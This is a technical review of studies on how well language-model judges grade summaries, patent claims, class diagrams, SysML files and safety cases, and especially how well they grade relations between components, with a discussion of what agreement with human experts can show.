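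Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, studied human-written summaries to see what information people include in different fields. News summaries tended to cover background, immediate impact, public statements and future implications. Summaries of medical papers tended to cover findings, experiments, treatment and prevention, while those of government reports covered evaluations, recommendations, regulation and money. A judge told only to look for "important information" has to identify which of these lists applies.

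Facts can also be harder to check in technical text, even for people. Three paid online workers compared each summary sentence with its source, helped by arguments that language models had written for and against it. Their agreement, corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha), was 0.67 for news, 0.64 for government reports and 0.46 for medical papers. Doctors might have agreed more on the medical papers. But if human grades are noisier in a technical field, a model's grades will correlate less with them even if the model is no worse at grading.

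### Seven datasets, from news to patents

In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests. They applied the same judges and older measures to seven sets of human-graded summaries. Three sets came from news, and the others from Reddit posts, scientific papers, government reports and patents.

The judges were three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each read the source and the summary, gave scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and coverage, and explained each score in a sentence or two. Nguyen and colleagues also combined the three judges' scores by averaging them, by taking a majority vote, or by having a fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, weigh the judges' explanations. The table compares the best Kendall's tau among the three judges and three combinations with the best among 20 versions of the older measures.

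| Summaries | Quality | Best judge or combination | Best older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| News (SummEval) | Coverage | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Scientific papers | Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Scientific papers | Coverage | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Government reports | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Government reports | Coverage | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The judges easily beat the other measures on news summaries. SummaC, which uses a small model to check whether the source supports the summary, beat the judges by a wide margin on the accuracy of paper summaries and the coverage of report summaries. But the judges did better than the older measures on the accuracy of report summaries. The papers and reports were about equally long, and the same 12 programs summarised both, so length alone cannot explain why the judges failed on different qualities in the two sets.

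Some of these gaps may be luck. The correlations appear to be system-level, and with only 12 programs to rank, two unrelated rankings will produce a tau above 0.43 or below −0.43 about one time in twenty. The table also shows the best of many measures, chosen after the fact. The result for the coverage of reports is less likely to be luck, because all six judges and combinations scored between −0.31 and 0.02. A variant of the 8-billion-parameter judge, labelled "micro" in the paper, did better, at 0.36, but still scored well below SummaC.

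The differences between the sets also have several possible causes. Papers and reports are longer than news articles, they cover other fields, and human graders marked them sentence by sentence instead of on a five-point scale. The judges were also weak by current standards, and the study can't show whether a stronger model would do much better on the same papers.

### The effect of length

Nguyen and colleagues blame the failures on length, saying that the papers and reports average about 27,000 words, more than the judges can process reliably. However, their table probably counts characters rather than words. It gives 9,754 "words" for the average patent's abstract and claims, but these parts average only about 1,700 tokens (pieces of words) in a larger collection of patents described in *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2026).

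If so, the papers and reports are about 4,500 words long, considerably shorter than a complete patent. This makes the result more worrying for anyone with a long engineering report, because the judges would have failed on documents well within the length such models can read.

How the developer asks for the grade also matters. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, used the same 32-billion-parameter model, Linkbricks-V6, to measure coverage without asking it for a score.

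1. The model reads the source and writes 6 to 12 questions about its key information.
2. It tries to answer each question from the summary alone, and marks a question as unanswerable if the summary does not contain the answer.
3. The coverage score is the share of questions it could answer. If it wrote ten questions and the summary answered seven, the score is 0.7.

The accuracy method reversed the procedure. The model wrote questions and answers based on the summary, then answered the same questions from the source, and a program compared the two sets of answers in one of three ways. The table gives Kendall's tau for both methods, using the best of the three comparisons for accuracy.

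| Linkbricks-V6 as the judge | Asked for a score | Asking and answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, accuracy | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Papers, coverage | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Reports, accuracy | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Reports, coverage | −0.14 | 0.52 |

The model could evidently find the important information in a government report, but it did not do so when asked for a coverage score. This supports the view that the grading procedure matters as much as the model. It also fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a judge does almost as well with a few relevant sentences as with the whole source. But using questions made the model much worse at grading the accuracy of report summaries, perhaps because 4 to 10 questions check only a small part of a long summary. A developer would therefore need to test each quality separately.

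### A perfect correlation on patents

*LLM-ReSum* reports a tau of 1.00 for the accuracy of patent summaries with two of the combinations. The summaries came from PatentSumEval, a dataset that Nguyen and colleagues built from 30 patents on communication and streaming technology. Six programs summarised the abstract and claims of each patent, giving 180 summaries. The paper's abstract describes these as "expert-evaluated", but the graders were three master's students in computer science and engineering.

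Some of the errors were severe. One patent defined "RIBS" as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", which the model LongT5 turned into "bribs coordination". Other models copied long phrases or left out key claims.

A system-level tau of 1.00 means only that the judges ranked the programs in the same order as the students did, and there were probably only five programs to rank. Five programs form ten pairs, so without ties tau changes in steps of 0.2, which matches the reported values of 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. Six programs form 15 pairs and could not produce 0.80 without ties.

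The significance level also suggests that the 1.00 was calculated from five programs, although the dataset has six. The paper marks the 1.00 as significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Five programs have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so the probability of a perfect match or a perfect reversal by chance is 2 in 120, or 1.7%. With six programs it would be 0.3%, which is significant at the 1% level.

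| Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's tau | Chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 in 120 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 14 in 120 |

The majority vote of the same three judges scored 0.60, only two pairs of programs short of the perfect result. ROUGE-1, the simplest form of ROUGE, scored 0.80, one pair short. BLEU, another measure based on shared words, scored −0.80, almost a complete reversal. The ranking is too short to show which measures work, since two such similar measures got opposite results.

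### Word overlap and patent claims

Patent-CE, the dataset of patent claims that Jiang and colleagues built in 2025, allows a better comparison because its experts judged individual pairs of claims. On news summaries, G-Eval's scores correlated much more strongly with human judgments than ROUGE-1's did (Spearman correlations of 0.514 and 0.192). On the overall quality of patent claims, G-Eval's correlation was slightly lower than ROUGE-1's (0.310 and 0.332).

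The fall from 0.514 to 0.310 means little by itself, because the news figure is calculated from scores for many summaries, while each comparison in Patent-CE has only three possible outcomes. But within each dataset the two methods were tested the same way, and G-Eval's large lead on news disappeared on patents.

Its performance also varied with the criterion. The table gives Spearman correlations with the patent experts on four of the five criteria.

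| | Completeness | Clarity | Terminology | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.410 | 0.481 | 0.353 | 0.310 |
| Best word-overlap measure | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.355 | 0.369 |
| Trained evaluator | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.424 | 0.602 |

G-Eval did better than word overlap on completeness and clarity, about the same on terminology and worse on overall quality. The correlations come from 184 test pairs, so a measured value of 0.310 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.44, and the gap between 0.310 and 0.369 may be chance. But even a tie is a poor result for GPT-4, because the overlap measures only count matching words and phrases.

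Jiang and colleagues suggest that counting words works here because the candidate claims differ more in wording than in meaning. Both candidates describe the same invention as the reference, so they are nearly always close to it in meaning, but the reference uses wording meant to satisfy patent examiners. In one example, the weaker claim writes "a annular edge" and "comprises" where the reference has "an annular edge" and "further comprising". These differences affect a score based on exact words but may have little effect on one based on meaning. BERTScore, which compares meanings, reached only 0.268 on overall quality.

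This advantage depends on having a good reference, which a drafter working on a new invention does not have.

The trained evaluator is a small model trained on the other 1,044 comparisons in Patent-CE to score the better claim higher by a set margin and to give nearly equal scores to claims that the experts considered equal. It succeeded partly because its training judgements came from the same sources as the test judgements, and it might do less well with other experts. Still, its success shows that the experts' overall preferences followed a pattern that a small model could learn and that GPT-4 did not pick up from its instructions. Jiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was trained on too few patents.

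### A patent rubric with much better results

In *PatentScore*, Yoo, Xu and Cao (2025) report much closer agreement using a weaker model than GPT-4. They had GPT-4o-mini write the first claim for each of 400 patents and then grade the claims from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including structure, punctuation and ambiguous scope. Another criterion, antecedent basis, requires a claim to introduce "a processor" before it refers to "the processor". The model graded each criterion ten times. A formula then combined the average scores with BERTScore, which was given almost no weight.

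The result had a Pearson correlation of 0.819 with the average score from three human graders, one legal expert and two PhD candidates. The graders' correlations with one another ranged from 0.795 to 0.847. An average of three people's scores is steadier than one person's and therefore easier to match, but the agreement is still high. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.745 and 0.731 with the same criteria. GPTScore, which also uses a language model but has no patent criteria, had a correlation of 0.013.

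This is good evidence that judges can grade some qualities of a patent claim if the rubric describes them. But many of those qualities concern form, which a reader can check in the text. PatentScore does not compare the claim with earlier inventions, so it cannot show whether the claim is new. The test used claims from only one model, which was also the main judge.

Word overlap correlated slightly negatively with the graders' scores in this study, at −0.117 for BLEU and −0.159 for one form of ROUGE. This probably differs from the Patent-CE result because PatentScore compares claims for 400 different inventions. Overlap then depends largely on how easy the original wording is to guess, which has little to do with quality. Word overlap is therefore not a dependable substitute for a judge on patents either.

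### Complete patent applications

Jiang and colleagues published a drafting benchmark in August 2026 that covers complete patent applications. Systems drafted claims and a full description from a plain-language account of an invention. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each draft with the granted patent and scored it from 0 to 100 on several qualities. A licensed patent attorney and a trainee also compared pairs of drafts for 60 inventions, and the researchers used the attorney's verdicts as the expert decisions. The table shows how often the judge's preferences matched those verdicts and how well the attorney and the trainee agreed.

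| Quality | Judge and attorney (raw agreement) | Attorney and trainee (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 82% | 0.79 |
| Consistency | 76% | 0.73 |
| Clarity | 68% | 0.71 |
| Legality | 62% | 0.65 |

The judge did best on completeness, where it could look for the same content in the draft and the granted patent. It did worst on legality, which here means following the legal and stylistic rules of drafting. The human graders also agreed least on legality, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be matters of opinion. Still, their kappa of 0.65 is fairly high, and the judge's 62% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing if one draft always had to win. *Vibe Patenting* found a similar split, with a judge that ranked drawings well and claim strength badly.

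A second judge, GLM-5.2, preferred the same draft as DeepSeek-V3 in about 85% of description comparisons and 82% of claim comparisons. The two models therefore probably shared many of their errors on legality, and adding a second judge would have exposed few of them.

The benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of length, although its patents average about 11,200 tokens. The judge scored the whole text, but the human evaluators focused on the first independent claim and selected passages of the description, so they could have missed a contradiction between two distant sections.

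### G-Eval on other models

A method that works with one model may also fail with another, even on the same documents. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied G-Eval's prompts to SummEval again, using seven small open models with up to 14 billion parameters, some of them much newer than GPT-4.

Guo and colleagues checked what the models were most likely to write next at the point where G-Eval reads the probability of each score. In 44,800 readings, the most likely token was never one of the permitted scores. G-Eval's form ends with a label such as "Coherence:" and no space, so the models put most of their probability on a space. In a test on a smaller sample, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, gave the five scores a combined probability of about 0.001%.

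The method returns a grade even when the model gives almost no probability to any of the five scores, because it rescales the five probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.000002 to a 3, 0.000005 to a 4, 0.000003 to a 5, and zero to a 1 or a 2. Rescaling turns the first three into 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The grade is the average score weighted by these probabilities, which is 4.1, the same as if the model had given 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the first place.

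Some of these grades were useful. Their correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63 across the seven models and four qualities. Attaching a space to each permitted score made all five options begin with the same token, so every summary got the same grade. When Guo and colleagues instead put the space in the prompt and scored each option in full, agreement with the human ratings rose in 19 of the 28 cases and fell in 9.

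Instructions inside a document can cause a related failure. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question and asked it to forecast how many readers out of 100 would answer correctly. In 118 of 120 cases, its most likely next token was an answer to the question itself. Starting the model's reply with the opening words of a forecast largely corrected this. Test procedures and maintenance manuals are full of instructions, so they may carry a similar risk, although the experiment did not include either type of document.

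Guo and colleagues did not test models that are available only through a company's interface, so their finding cannot explain GPT-4's weak results on Patent-CE. Liu and colleagues' original test with GPT-4 avoided the problem because they counted the scores that the model wrote out. The problem matters most to firms that run open models on their own computers, as patent firms often must because they cannot send unpublished inventions to an outside service. Firms that run open models can avoid it by having the model write out its score.

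## Whether relations between components are harder to grade than the components

A judge that recognises components well but relations poorly would give a high mark to the altered mobile-device claim, which is wrong only about where the applications run. Tests suggest that judges grade relations less accurately than components, but the gap is often modest and may have other causes. The most consistent finding is that models accept too many links, treating two things as connected when a text only mentions them together or links them indirectly.

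### Why relations might be harder

A judge needs 12 checks to confirm that a specification contains 12 components. Those components form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, any of which could be linked. If direction matters, as it does for a pipe or a data feed, there are 132 possible links. A judge that checks only the links in the text has far fewer to read, perhaps 15 or 20, but it will not find missing links.

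Each link also contains more information than a component's name. "The valve feeds the tank" specifies two components, a type of relation and a direction, and many links also include a number, such as one controller for up to four pumps. The two components may be described pages apart, so the judge has to find both passages and work out that they concern the same valve.

Two experts can also draw different designs from the same requirement and both be right. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) gives the example of a requirement that students enrol in courses. The requirement doesn't specify how many courses a student may take, or whether enrolment is a simple link or a separate part of the program with its own data.

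Models that draw diagrams have trouble with relations as well. In the same study, relations scored lower than any other element for every model and prompt. *NOMAD* (2025) describes a system that divides the drawing among several model agents. The system eliminated missing and extra relations, but many still had the wrong direction or type. A model that makes these mistakes when drawing may also overlook them when grading, though neither study tested this.

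### Students' class diagrams

The most detailed comparison of components and relations is in *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), in which six open models graded class diagrams from a university exam. The diagrams were in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. A class diagram shows the parts of a program, called *classes*, as boxes and the links between them, called *associations*, as lines. Numbers at the ends of a line give its *multiplicity*, which is how many of one thing may link to another.

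The diagrams came from 92 first-year students, who had to model the charging stations of a fictional electricity supplier. The rubric had 40 criteria, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Three teaching assistants who had taken the course divided the diagrams among themselves and graded them from pictures. The models read a text version of each diagram, which a program had produced from the drawing file. Each model gave 3,680 verdicts, one for each criterion on each diagram, and explained each verdict.

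Overall, the models matched the assistants on 85% to 89% of verdicts, with GLM 4.7 the highest at 88.56%. The table shows accuracy by type of criterion, taking the assistants' verdicts as correct.

| What the criterion covers | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The best-recognised classes | Charging Station | 97.5% |
| Associations | a charging station has charging ports | 84.7% |
| Multiplicities | a charging port belongs to one charging station | 82.7% |
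| Chains of associations | charging port to session to transaction | 81% to 82% |
| A class introduced late in the task | Maintenance Operator | 55% to 60% |

The gap of 13 to 15 points between the best-recognised classes and the relations probably exaggerates how much harder relations are to grade, because it compares the easiest classes with averages for associations and multiplicities. Nearly every student may also have drawn a charging station, which would make chance agreement higher for that class than for multiplicities. Cohen's kappa would correct for chance agreement, but the researchers report only accuracy.

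The text version may also have caused some errors. Students sometimes put a multiplicity in the field meant for the association's name, or wrote "many" instead of a star. The conversion program repaired such mistakes where it could, but could not attach free text to a particular line. An assistant looking at the picture might see a number beside the right line when the judge had none to read. Class names had their own field in the file, so they were less prone to this problem.

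### Why the total scores look better

GLM 4.7's total scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.798 with the assistants' and differed from them by an average of 3.22 points out of 40. The researchers explain that errors on single criteria tend to cancel out. If a judge wrongly withholds three points and wrongly awards two, the total is off by only one point, but five verdicts are wrong, and so is the feedback the student gets on those criteria.

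However, the errors did not cancel completely. Five of the six models were noticeably harsher than the assistants. Qwen3-80B scored a criterion too low 5.6 times for every time it scored one too high, and its average error was −0.087 points per criterion. Over 40 criteria, that adds up to about −3.5 points, which accounts for most of its average error of 4.37.

Gemma3-27b had almost no bias, at −0.007 points per criterion or about −0.3 per diagram, because its errors cancelled out across the class. They did not cancel out within each student's diagram, so its totals differed from the assistants' by an average of 3.48 points.

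The correlation could be high even if no errors cancelled out. Good students tend to earn more points of every kind, so a judge that graded only the classes well could still rank the students roughly correctly. A total score can therefore hide poor grading of relations, much as the overall score in *Vibe Patenting* hid the judge's failure on claim strength.

### Whether errors build up along a chain

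The researchers also conclude that models become less reliable as they trace longer paths through a diagram. One possible reason is that errors compound, but independent errors would lower accuracy more than was observed. If a judge reads each association correctly 84.7% of the time, independently of the others, it should read three correctly 61% of the time (0.847³). The actual figure was 81% to 82%. The researchers' own example, from charging port to session to transaction, has three classes but only two links, for which the predicted accuracy is 72%, still about ten points too low.

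The models agreed with the assistants only about three percentage points less often on chains than on single associations, and one model may account for this gap. On one of the two chain criteria, Gemma3-27b matched the assistants 46.7% of the time, because it awarded points that they had withheld. If the published figure for chains is an average over the six models, the other five must have averaged about 88% on that criterion, above the 84.7% for associations in general.

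Accuracy fell much further on the three criteria about the Maintenance Operator, to as low as 55.1%. This class appears near the end of the exam's case description, and the researchers suspect that the models neglect details that come late. But they say the prompt contained the student's diagram, the rubric and the answer format, and they don't mention the case description. If the models never read the case description, its order could not have affected them directly. They might instead have neglected the end of the rubric, where these were criteria 38 to 40 of 40. Or students running out of time may have drawn the last class in odd ways. Moving the three criteria to the top of the rubric would help separate these explanations.

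At least two of the three criteria concern relations (an association and a multiplicity), so their low scores may reflect both the late class and the difficulty of grading relations. Another multiplicity, outside this group, reached only 65.6%, which suggests that some relations are hard to grade wherever they appear. Results for the Maintenance Operator also varied by model. GLM 4.7's average score for the operator's multiplicity was within 0.011 points of the assistants', but Qwen3-80B and Mistral-24B often withheld points on the hardest criteria, with biases as large as −0.25.

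### Links in patent claims

In Patent-CE, GPT-4 following G-Eval chose the same answer as the patent experts in 54.8% of cases for completeness and 54.8% for logical linkage. Guessing would give about 33%. GPT-4's Spearman correlation for linkage was 0.385, close to the 0.410 for completeness. It did worst on terminology, where it chose the experts' answer 45.9% of the time.

This is evidence against a large gap between components and relations, but not against a moderate one. With only 184 test pairs, the margin of error on each 54.8% is about seven points either way.

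The linkage criterion may also be a weak test of whether a judge understands links. ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, did as well as GPT-4, with 54.3% accuracy and a correlation of 0.391. In an example that Jiang and colleagues discuss, the claim with better linkage uses "wherein" to tie a feature to the rest of the device, and the weaker claim leaves this out. Matching words can partly detect that drafting fault. But ROUGE-L would give nearly full marks to the altered mobile-device claim, whose error is a false statement about where the applications run.

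### Tests with inserted errors

A more direct method is to insert one fault into a correct document and test whether the judge detects it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, did this with argument graphs, which divide a short argument into statements and show which statements support or attack others. They inserted 404 faults of four kinds into 112 human-annotated graphs and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review each graph three times.

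| Inserted fault | Found at least once | Found all three times |
|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 96% | 93% |
| Two elements have the same identifier | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to an element that doesn't exist | 100% | 100% |
| Statements support each other in a circle | 97% | 97% |

Gemini found circles as reliably as missing fields, even though a judge has to follow several links to find a circle. However, the graphs had only three to ten elements, and Bąba and Chudziak cite other research in which models became worse at reasoning about graphs as the graphs grew.

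The judge was less reliable on correct graphs. It flagged 11 of the 112 (9.8%) as faulty and gave different verdicts on identical requests for 6.2%. If a firm used it to check 100 graphs, 10 of them faulty, the judge would flag nearly all the faulty ones and about 9 of the 90 correct ones, so almost half of the flagged graphs would be correct.

These false objections show a weakness in how the judge reads relations. They were more common in graphs with exceptions, which are premises that block an argument, than in other graphs (13.8% compared with 5.6%). In some cases the judge found the link between the exception and the argument but read it as support, even though the prompt explained the convention.

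None of the four inserted faults tests for that mistake, because they all damage the graph's structure. The altered mobile-device claim has a sound structure but a false link. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) uses inserted errors closer to this kind. SysML v2 is a language for describing engineered systems. Its compiler checks only whether a description follows the language's rules, so it accepts a connection between a port for mechanical torque and one for electrical power. Of the 1,402 faults of meaning the researchers created, 93% were incompatible connections like this one.

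They asked two small coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder and DeepSeek Coder, to repair the files.

| Repaired correctly | Qwen2.5 Coder (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepSeek Coder (6.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors, before training | 17.6% | 36.1% |
| Faults of meaning, before training | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Faults of meaning, with the relevant rules in the prompt | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Faults of meaning, after training on similar ones | 95.7% | 91.9% |

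The models found faults of meaning much harder than grammar errors, but for the grammar errors they also received the compiler's error message as a clue. A repair counted only if it matched the original file exactly, so a model could spot a bad connection and still fail by fixing it in another valid way. The untrained models recognised correct files as correct only 54% and 29% of the time.

After training, both models repaired more than nine in ten of the faults. This result is limited because the same program generated the training and test faults, and real engineers make more varied mistakes. It still suggests that small models can learn to recognise incompatible connections, even though stating the rules in the prompt hardly helped them.

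Neither test measured whether a leading model could find a plausible but false link inserted into a full-length patent or engineering report. Such a test would show much better how judges handle errors like the one in the mobile-device claim.

### Mentioned together or actually linked

In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Engagement in Computational Thinking* (2026), human graders of student physics essays gave credit only when a student explained how the parts of a system were connected. They noticed that the language model judge often gave credit when the right terms merely appeared in the same passage. The judge's scores for overall quality averaged 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.62 from the human graders.

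Studies of causal links have found similar results. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether 12 open models could tell which variables directly cause which others in six networks with known links. The models accepted too many links. Most of the links they wrongly accepted were indirect or reversed, and the models were often highly confident about them.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that models were better at choosing the direction of a causal link than at deciding whether one existed. For example, a model might reasonably predict that a kinked breathing tube causes a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen) by disturbing ventilation, but the medical network used in the test has no link between the two.

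The studies disagree about how well models handle direction, but in both the models tended to add links. Both tested what the models already knew, without giving them a document. Judges may do better when the document states the links. But a judge that fills gaps from general knowledge could overlook a missing link in a specification by assuming, for example, that a pump and its controller are connected.

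Some judges do fairly well when they check one relation at a time. A knowledge graph stores facts as *triples*, each made up of two things and the relation between them. In *ThinkEval* (2025), GPT-4o correctly accepted 71 triples, wrongly accepted 10 and wrongly rejected 12. Its precision was 88% (the share of accepted triples that were valid) and its recall was 86% (the share of valid triples that it accepted). *GraphMERT* (2025) describes GPT-5 as particularly strict about whether a relation runs in the right direction, which is encouraging but is not a measurement against experts.

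Scores on different tasks can also mislead about which task is harder. In *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested models on pictures of flowcharts. The best score was 83.81 for confirming or denying a stated link between two boxes and 35.30 for copying out the text. The gap doesn't show that links were easier to read than words, because guessing would earn about 50 on the yes-or-no questions, while the score for copying text fell with every wrong item.

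### Safety cases and requirements

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test results, so its value depends heavily on the links between them. A safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four such cases of 24 to 76 elements each, including one about security. The models scored each case from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether the argument was easy to follow and whether it had weaknesses. The models' average scores were similar, mostly around 3, but they agreed on individual scores about as often as they would by chance, with Fleiss' kappas between −0.16 and 0.15. Some disagreements may have been small, since this kappa counts a 2 and a 3 as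 disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5.

DeepSeek-R1 found a real gap in the safety case for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. One claim, that the design reduced the risk of giving too much of the drug, had no evidence or argument to support it. Other reviews mentioned elements that did not exist. Yu and colleagues had no list of the faults in each case, so they could not count how many the models missed. Instead, one of the researchers rated all the reviews. The study therefore shows that 2025 models could find a missing link in a safety case, but not how often they would.

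Engineers face a related problem in *requirements traceability*, which is linking each requirement to the design, code or test that fulfils it. *TraceLLM* (2026) describes a system that found about 60% to 70% of the true links. The researchers consider this too low for the system to be used without human oversight. They see its main use as narrowing an analyst's search, since a person can discard a false link much more easily than find a missing one.

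Even counting the links a model misses can be impractical. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) could report how many of a model's top five suggestions were right, but not how many links it missed, because no complete list of links existed. What counts as a link also varies with the purpose. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) notes that it depends on the kind of relation and on the answer key, not just on how similar two documents are.

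### One criterion for each link

The simplest remedy is to give each important link its own criterion, as the exam rubric did. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this for SysML. GPT-4.1 splits both the candidate and an expert's reference into small claims, each about one element or link, such as a connection between two ports. It then checks which of the candidate's claims the reference supports (precision) and which of the reference's claims the candidate covers (recall). The candidate can use different names and a different order from the reference.

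However, it gives every claim equal weight. The mobile-device claim has seven components and five listed relations, so the altered version would still match on 11 of 12 items and score 92%. A developer would have to give the critical link much more weight or make it a condition for passing. Jin and colleagues also do not report comparing GPT-4.1's verdicts with human graders' verdicts, so the method's accuracy is uncertain.

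*Selective Reception* (2026) applies a similar method to graphs of medieval biblical commentary. A judge checks each relation against its source passage, and a program calculates the scores. This tests whether a stated relation is true without needing a reference graph. To catch missing relations, the rubric's author still has to list the ones the document ought to contain.

### Comparing graphs

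Another approach is to extract the components and links from both a document and a reference, then compare the two graphs. The method in *Do LLMs Understand Context?* sorts the differences into different relations between the same two components, relations attached to the wrong components, extra triples and missing triples. A drafter would learn much more from this breakdown than from a single score.

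The program first has to match triples that mean the same thing, which it does by measuring how similar they are as sentences. "The applications run on the device" and "the applications run on the network" are very similar sentences. If the threshold is too loose, the program will match them and miss the error. If the threshold is too strict, the program will reject valid rewording, as the entailment graph in Kumar and colleagues' tests often did.

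The extraction step can also introduce errors. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found problems in 2.4% of 6,014 triples that a model had extracted from text, though only 0.27% of the triples had a distorted direction or meaning. If the errors are independent, a document with 30 links has about a 52% chance of at least one faulty triple and an 8% chance of at least one distorted relation. A careful firm would check any reported difference against the original text before sending a document back.

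Seibert (2026), in *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings*, tested five automatic measures on 39 pairs of software models, each with a language model's attempt and an expert's reference. One measure, graph edit distance, finds the smallest set of changes that turns one diagram into the other. Human graders had scored classes, attributes and associations separately, giving half credit for partial matches such as an association with the wrong multiplicity. None of the five measures was best on every criterion, and Seibert suggests combining several.

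### Rule-based checks

An ordinary program can find some faults in relations without a language model, such as circular dependencies, links to missing elements and duplicate identifiers. Bąba and Chudziak's program found all 404 inserted faults and made no false objections. It took about a thousandth of a second per graph, while the language-model judge took 2.8 seconds. The perfect score is partly a result of the study's design, because they kept only faults that the program detected as intended, but this kind of check gives the same answer every time.

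Rules can also catch many mistakes in student diagrams if an instructor supplies a correct version. Seibert describes an earlier system that covered 83 of 97 known types of mistake. When it allowed for synonyms, it found 93% of the mistakes in real students' work, and 79% of its reports were correct.

In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, Liang, Liang and Wang (2026) tried to correct diagrams that language models had drawn for three software projects. Their methods removed all the unused classes and circular dependencies, both of which a program can detect exactly. They repaired 85% of the problems with key classes but only 46% of those with the links between classes. A program can detect that a class has no links, but deciding which links it should have requires understanding what the software is for.

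Rules can also check only the properties that someone has written down. In another of Bąba and Chudziak's experiments, a model filled in graphs whose format listed the permitted values for some fields but not for the type of argument. The model never broke the listed restrictions, but it entered invalid argument types in 21% of the graphs, in some cases entering a type of relation instead. The checking program could not detect these errors because it had no list of valid argument types. Adding one would have solved this with almost no effort.

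The same applies to incompatible ports in SysML. Al-Shami and colleagues wrote down which physical types may connect, and used these rules to create faults and to guide the models. A program could also apply the rules directly and flag every torque port connected to an electrical one, without a language model.

Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running the exact checks first and using a judge only for what they cannot decide, such as whether a graph matches the text it came from. This suits SysML files and class diagrams, which programs can already read. A patent or an engineering report is mostly prose, so a model or a person would first have to extract the links and could make mistakes. Even if the links were extracted correctly, the altered mobile-device claim would pass the structural checks, because applications can run on a network. A judge would still have to compare the claim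 with the inventor's description.

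## What agreement with experts proves when experts disagree

Developers usually treat experts as the standard and argue that a language model judge can replace an expert because it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical case. Its judges reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 with the combined verdicts of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. The paper concludes that this supports using the judges to score its whole benchmark.

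The first step of the argument fails if the experts share no standard, or share a mistake. The second step depends on how many documents the experts graded and who the judge is compared with. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the judge's errors are no worse in kind than an expert's. For example, an attorney and a model judge might each disagree with a second attorney on 10% of patent claims, but the first attorney might disagree over borderline wording, while the model disagrees on every claim with a false link.

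### When experts barely agree

The judges in SLR-Eval needed a kappa of 0.75 to match the human reviewers, and those in PRBench needed only 0.59. The bar can be much lower. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an automated system test research ideas and write reports on the results. To check whether GPT-5.5 could compare the reports, they recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with an expert 68% of the time.

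Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' 58% is a kappa of only about 0.16. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better and that every expert picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58, which gives p = 0.7

If experts pick the better report 70% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with an expert only 70% of the time. To reach 68%, the judge would have to be right 95% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. On this reading, GPT-5.5 is far better than the experts. But the agreement figures also fit another explanation, in which many of the pairs had no better report and the judge and some of the experts shared a preference, such as for longer reports.

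These figures are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The judge matched the experts' majority on 8 of the 10 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Random guessing would match the majority on 8 or more pairs about one time in twenty.

### One expert or the majority

The 8 out of 10 can't be compared with the 58% in any case, because a majority of five experts is more reliable than one expert. Under the same assumptions, the majority would pick the better report 84% of the time. A judge exactly as good as a single expert would agree with that majority 63% of the time, five points more than two experts agree with each other, so it would wrongly appear better than an expert.

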